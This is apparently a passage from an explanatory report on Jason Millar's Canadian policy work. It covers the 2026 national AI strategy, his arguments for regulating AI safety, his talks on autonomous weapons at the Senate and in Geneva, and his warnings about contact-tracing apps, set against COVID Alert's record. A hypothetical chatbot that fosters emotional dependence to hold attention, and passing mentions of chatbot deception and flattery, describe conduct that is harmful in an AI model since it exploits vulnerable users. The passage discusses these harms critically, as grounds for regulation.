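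Prime Minister Mark Carney released a new national AI strategy on June 4, 2026, after months of delay. Its main aims were jobs, wider use of AI and sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology (Ha, 2026, *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*). It contained $2.3 billion in spending but few details on new privacy rules (Riehl, 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*). The government also promised education for all Canadians and protection for workers and children, but *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) found that the document gave few timelines. The Conservative opposition and independent experts called the 50-page strategy "very short on details" (Global News, *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*).

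Nichols (2026) reported in *Q&A* that Solomon argues for adoption because AI is a foundational technology and Canada needs digital alternatives under its own control. If AI becomes as basic to the economy as electricity, a country that hesitates may have to buy all of it from abroad on other countries' terms. The G7 paper gives this argument some support, since it treats under-trust as a real problem. But it also warns that failing to set clear rules on accountability could undermine trust and limit the benefits of AI. On that view, a government that wants rapid adoption has a reason to fill in the missing details.

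There is no confirmed record that Millar or CRAiEDL testified or submitted a brief on Bill C-27, contributed to the AI strategy consultation, or appeared in the parliamentary AI studies of 2025 and 2026, though they may have done so. The committees' witness lists and published briefs would settle whether they took part in Parliament's work. Participation in the consultation is harder to check because Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published the results as a summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026).

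### Millar's case for regulation in 2026

In October 2026, Millar discussed AI safety on the podcast *Wonks and War Rooms* with its host, University of Ottawa professor Elizabeth Dubois. According to the episode summary in PolCommTech's *Ethics, Engineering and AI* (2026), they talked about why safety means different things to ethicists and engineers, and how harms such as misinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots are missed when the two groups communicate.

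In a hypothetical case, an engineer might call a chatbot safe because it refuses to explain how to build a bomb and passes its security tests, while an ethicist might call it unsafe because a lonely user talks to it for six hours a day and has stopped calling his friends. If the company's safety tests cover only bombs and security, the chatbot can pass them all while the user gets worse. The G7 paper's definition of trustworthiness has the same gap, since a chatbot designed to hold people's attention fulfils its purpose when they can't stop using it.

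The summary ends by saying that policymakers shouldn't assume engineers will get this right "with regulation". This should probably read "without regulation", because the previous sentence includes regulation among the things that matter. That reading also fits an essay from a few weeks earlier, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), in which Millar asked why the heads of AI companies would voluntarily add time and cost to their products when competitors would not, and dismissed the idea that they wanted to regulate themselves.

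Millar also blames attention to existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, for drawing money and regulatory effort toward future disasters. He thinks it has also helped create a permissive environment in which present harms, such as deception and loss of privacy, have spread. He argues that these harms are relatively easy to address and that large failures tend to grow out of small ones, so fixing today's faults is also the best protection against a catastrophe.

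The second part of this argument is stronger than the first. Canada's recent reluctance to regulate is easier to explain by the government's stated aims of jobs, sovereignty and adoption. Millar himself lists the political demand for adoption among the pressures on companies. Many people who worry about extinction also want binding limits on AI, so their concern is hardly the call for inaction he describes. Some dangers may not shrink when the smaller faults are fixed. For example, a chatbot that respects privacy and never flatters its users could still help someone design a pathogen.

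His doubts about self-regulation don't depend on the dispute over existential risk. A company that tests whether users become emotionally dependent on its chatbot, and makes it less engaging as a result, may lose users to a rival that skips the test. A legal requirement would apply to both companies, so neither would lose users to the other for being careful.

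## Military robots and contact-tracing apps

According to Millar's university biographies, including the one in the Ian R. Kerr Archive, he gave expert testimony on highly automated military robots at the Senate and at United Nations weapons talks. Each claim matches a dated record from outside his university, but the Senate record describes a discussion hosted by one party's caucus, not a committee hearing.

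### The Senate session of May 2017

On May 3, 2017, Millar, then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Ottawa, spoke at an "Open Caucus" on military uses of robotics and AI. The Senate Liberal Caucus' *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2017) names the other witnesses as Jeremy Littlewood, an assistant professor of international affairs, and Ian Glenn, the head of the drone company ING Robotic Aviation. The Senate Liberals had opened these meetings to the public in 2014 and intended them to be non-partisan.

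Unlike a committee hearing, the session could not lead to a formal report with recommendations. "Testimony at the Senate" is still an understandable shorthand, because the session took place in Parliament's Centre Block and the caucus called its speakers witnesses. The biographies may also refer to a separate committee appearance, and Senate committee witness lists would show whether there was one.

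Ian Kerr, not Millar, gave the warnings about "killer robots" that made the news that spring. At an earlier Open Caucus, on March 29, Kerr told senators that to deploy such weapons is to "relinquish control by delegating the kill decision to the machine itself", as quoted in Global News' *Ottawa's artificial intelligence push has some concerned over 'killer robots'* (2017).

### The weapons talks in Geneva

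Millar addressed diplomats in Geneva in April 2015, two years before he addressed senators. Ninety countries were meeting there to discuss autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without human intervention. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes*, the record kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists Millar as one of five invited experts in a session on April 15.

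His paper was called "Meaningful Human Control and Dual-Use Technology". Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. For example, software that helps a delivery drone recognize a front door could help an armed drone find one. Wareham (2015) noted in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, that the session also covered lessons from the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

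"Meaningful human control" is the idea that people must keep real control over decisions to target and attack. Ireland called the concept critical, France had found it too vague, and the United States preferred to talk about human judgment. Canada's delegates asked questions about it after the experts spoke. This is the closest documented contact between Millar and federal officials on weapons, though Wareham doesn't record which expert the Canadians questioned.

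### The case for handing decisions to expert robots

Millar's most detailed argument about giving up control to machines is in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, a chapter that he and Kerr first drafted for a 2012 conference. The chapter is about doctors and drivers, not soldiers, so it does not state Millar's views on military robots. But it examines a premise that also matters for weapons, that a machine might do the job better than a person. Israel's delegates suggested in Geneva that careful use of autonomous weapons might even improve compliance with the laws of war.

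The chapter's main example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson's programmers understood its code but couldn't predict its answers, because the program drew on a vast and changing body of information. Millar and Kerr compare this to the tacit knowledge of human experts, who often can't state their skill as rules. They would call a robot an expert if strong evidence showed that it consistently performed a well-defined set of expert tasks better, on average, than the average human expert.

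The argument then draws on evidence-based medicine. A pharmacist should recommend the drug that the best evidence favours, and by the same reasoning a hospital should let the machine decide if the machine has the better record. The paper calls this the "normative pull" of evidence. It is hardest to resist in an emergency, when a doctor and a machine disagree and nobody has time to compare their reasons. On this account, a doctor who overrules the machine and saves the patient was lucky, because the machine's better record was the only thing that distinguished the two opinions beforehand.

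Millar and Kerr imagine a robot that is right nine times out of ten and a human who is right seven times out of ten. Suppose both are right in 65 of 100 cases. The robot alone is then right in 25, the human alone in 5, and neither in 5. A hospital that always sides with the human gets those 5 cases right but gets the 25 wrong. A different overlap would change these numbers, but the robot alone would still be right in 20 more cases than the human alone.

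However, averages don't show whether the human or the robot is better at particular kinds of cases. If the 5 cases that only the human gets right all involve children, and the 25 that only the robot gets right all involve adults, the hospital could let doctors decide for children and the robot decide for adults. It would then get 95 cases right, more than either would alone. Millar and Kerr accept that machines sometimes make obvious errors, but they doubt that people can reliably recognize them in the moment. Their doubt is reasonable for split-second decisions, but less persuasive where testing has already shown which kinds of cases the machine handles badly.

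Responsibility becomes unclear once the machine decides. Product liability law deals with defects, and a machine that errs at its normal rate may not be defective. When a doctor makes a mistake, a court can ask the doctor to explain the diagnosis and ask other doctors whether it was sound. A hospital that relied on a machine may be able to offer only the machine's track record, which justifies using the machine but doesn't explain why it was wrong about this patient. The paper leaves the choice of a liability rule open.

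Leah West, a Carleton University professor and former Canadian Forces officer, sees no such gap in war. She told Reevely (2026), in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots*, that whoever gives an AI system the freedom to attack is responsible for the result, just as an officer is responsible for approving a strike based on information known to be flimsy. Not understanding the system is no excuse, in her view. This identifies who is responsible, but a court would still have to decide whether that person had acted reasonably. An officer could cite excellent test results, and the court would again have to consider the system's track record.

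A different reply is that a better record is not enough when the task is killing. Heyns (2017), a human rights scholar who addressed the Geneva meeting the day after Millar, argued that the rights to life and dignity count against full autonomy even if machines become better than humans at targeting and could save many lives. How strongly evidence of better performance supports using a machine depends on agreement about what counts as a good outcome, which doctors and patients mostly have. If it matters in itself that a person makes the decision to kill, a count of mistaken deaths leaves out part of what is at stake.

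West also told Reevely that current systems aren't yet ready to choose targets in areas full of civilians, so in those areas they would not meet the condition that Millar and Kerr set for handing a decision to a machine.

### Canada's position on autonomous weapons

The Canadian defence department's AI strategy requires that uses involving lethal force "always retain the human in the loop", Reevely reported in March 2026. It is less clear whether Canada wants a treaty that would bind other countries too. In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Martin calls the government's approach "studied ambiguity" because it has expressed support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons but avoided concrete support for negotiating binding rules.

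By March 2026, more than 70 countries, over half the members of the conventional weapons treaty, wanted to base negotiations on a draft known as the "rolling text", up from 42 the previous September. Martin urged Canada to join them, since the draft closely matches Canada's stated views on human control. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on September 1, Bonnie Docherty called the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework. The mandate for the talks was due to expire at a conference in November 2026.

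In Geneva in 2015, Canada said it had no plans to ever acquire fully autonomous weapons, but it supported neither a ban nor any other new law. By early 2020, the government had made a ban a foreign policy priority. The peace research group Project Ploughshares welcomed the change (*In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy*, 2020). The group's later *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* concluded that the government had never carried out this mandate. Canada had instead joined the United States and four other countries in proposing principles that appeared to be voluntary.

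Millar's appearances in Geneva and at the Open Caucus show participation, the first step in the test of effect. No known federal text on autonomous weapons cites him, and Canada's support for human control could have many other explanations. Eighteen countries had expressed interest in the concept in Geneva two days before he spoke. In November 2017, Kerr and other researchers wrote to the government asking it to lead on a ban, as The Fulcrum, a University of Ottawa student newspaper, reported. Campaigners such as Mines Action Canada were also asking for this.

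Parliament has shown little recent interest in autonomous weapons. The Commons industry committee finished hearing witnesses for a study of AI in June 2026, and Giuliani (2026) found that the subject came up only once, in testimony by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

### Five ways an app could make things worse

In April 2020, Bengio was in talks with the Quebec and federal governments about launching an AI-based contact-tracing app, which would warn people who might have been exposed to COVID-19. Phones would exchange anonymized estimates of their owners' risk, and the app would help users avoid riskier people and places. Millar responded in Policy Options, a Canadian public policy magazine, with five ways such an app could backfire, leaving aside its risks to privacy.

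He warned that the app could stigmatize whole communities. Even if it named no places, a user who received an alert after visiting only one shop could guess where the exposure had happened, and such guesses might worsen the discrimination Asian Canadians already faced. Users might also over-trust the app, treating it as a virus detector and relaxing their social distancing.

The alerts could also confuse users, who might overload telehealth lines and clinics with unnecessary calls and visits. Others might become more anxious, which could contribute to domestic violence, depression and suicide. People who receive too many notifications may start to ignore them, including the ones about public health. Millar cited a Dutch study suggesting that a reminder to wash your hands might make you less likely to do so promptly.

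Millar presented these as reasonably foreseeable outcomes and did not estimate how likely each one was. He argued more broadly that distancing seemed to be working but nobody knew exactly why, so nobody could tell whether an app would disrupt it. He compared releasing an unproven app to rushing an untested vaccine into production. The comparison supports testing but doesn't show how much is needed, because testing during an epidemic also delays whatever help the app could give.

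Millar (2020) also warned in *Side effects may vary*, published in the *Hill Times* on May 6, that governments could undermine trust in public health institutions when it mattered most if they endorsed an app that turned out to be useless or harmful. He wrote the chapter *Privacy, Ethics, and Contact-Tracing Apps* with two University of Ottawa colleagues, law professor Teresa Scassa and sociologist Kelly Bronson. Scassa, not Millar, appeared before the Commons industry committee on May 29, 2020.

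### What the government built

The federal app, COVID Alert, launched on July 31, 2020, and avoided some of these problems by doing much less than Bengio's proposal. Phones that came near each other exchanged random codes. A user who tested positive could enter a one-time key from a local health authority, and the app would then alert other users who had spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of that user. According to the privacy assessment in the Government of Canada's *COVID Alert*, the app did not report users' locations to health authorities. It therefore couldn't mark a neighbourhood as dangerous, but someone who had met only one person that week could still guess the source of an alert.

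The federal privacy commissioner reviewed the app before launch, and an advisory council with expertise in privacy, technology and public health met about every two weeks. According to Health Canada and the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the National COVID-19 Exposure Notification App* (2022), staff investigated 40 incidents and found no case in which the app had shared personal information. Health Canada also asked a federal-provincial committee about users' fatigue with public health measures and about the burden a proposed check-in feature might place on local health units. Both questions resemble concerns Millar had raised.

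Officials did much less to define success. They set no targets for effectiveness before the launch, and the app didn't start collecting usage data from phones until February 2021. The evaluators found some signs that the app had helped limit the spread of the virus but couldn't say by how much. In May 2021, ten months after the launch, officials told the council that battery-saving software on some Android phones could stop the app from working properly, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification App Advisory Council*. More testing might have found this problem earlier.

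### Uptake and the missing keys

COVID Alert's biggest problem, which was not among Millar's five, was that most people who tested positive never received a key. The Government of Canada (2021) reported that fewer than 5 percent of positive cases had obtained one, although more than 80 percent of the users who got a key entered it. Provinces and territories were responsible for distributing the keys, and federal officials had designed the app before they fully understood whether each province could do so. Alberta, British Columbia, Yukon and Nunavut never joined.

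About 21 percent of Canada's mobile device users eventually downloaded the app, according to the Western Standard, an Alberta news site. If 5 percent of infected people get a key, 80 percent of them enter it, and 21 percent of their contacts have the app, it can alert only 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.21 of those contacts, or fewer than 1 in 100. If every infected user had received a key, the app could have alerted 0.21 × 0.80 × 0.21, or about 3.5 in 100. With 50 percent uptake as well, which Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had said would make the app "extraordinarily useful", it could have alerted 20 in 100. These are rough estimates, since friends and relatives may be more likely than strangers to use the same app.

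By the end of May 2022, health authorities had issued 91,592 keys and users had entered 63,117, according to the Government of Canada's *COVID Alert performance metrics*. The Western Standard compared the number of keys entered with 3.9 million known infections and put the share at less than 2 percent. This makes the app look somewhat worse than it was, because the 3.9 million includes infections in places that never used it.

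Newfoundland and Labrador's experience suggests that use of the app could have been higher. In the first week of February 2021, 12.5 percent of people there who tested positive entered a key. The province's chief medical officer then promoted the app repeatedly on Twitter, and the share rose to about 31 percent the next week and 33 percent the week after. The evaluators attributed part of the increase to the tweets, though three weeks of data from one small province aren't enough to rule out other causes.

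With so few keys in circulation, the app was unlikely to overwhelm clinics or send its users too many alerts. The evaluators listed public doubt about its effectiveness as a barrier to use, which is closer to under-trust than to the over-trust that Millar feared. COVID Alert was a poor test of his warnings, which could still hold for an app that millions of people used every day and that sent frequent alerts.

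Health Canada shut the app down in June 2022. According to the Western Standard, the department said that less laboratory testing had meant fewer keys and therefore fewer alerts.

### Whether the warnings had any effect

No confirmed record shows that Millar or CRAiEDL advised Health Canada, the app's developers or the advisory council. The council's membership list would show whether he sat on it. His *Policy Options* article identifies him by his research chair and university department, not the lab, so it is credited to him alone.

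No known federal document cites Millar's articles as a reason for any feature of the app. Its strict privacy is more simply explained by the Apple and Google system it ran on, which did not allow the collection of identifying information. In 2022, evaluators from Health Canada and the Public Health Agency of Canada recommended setting targets in advance and demonstrating effectiveness earlier, partly to reduce public hesitancy about future apps. Millar had asked for something similar two years before, but the evaluators had just struggled to measure an app without targets, which was reason enough to make the recommendation without his articles.
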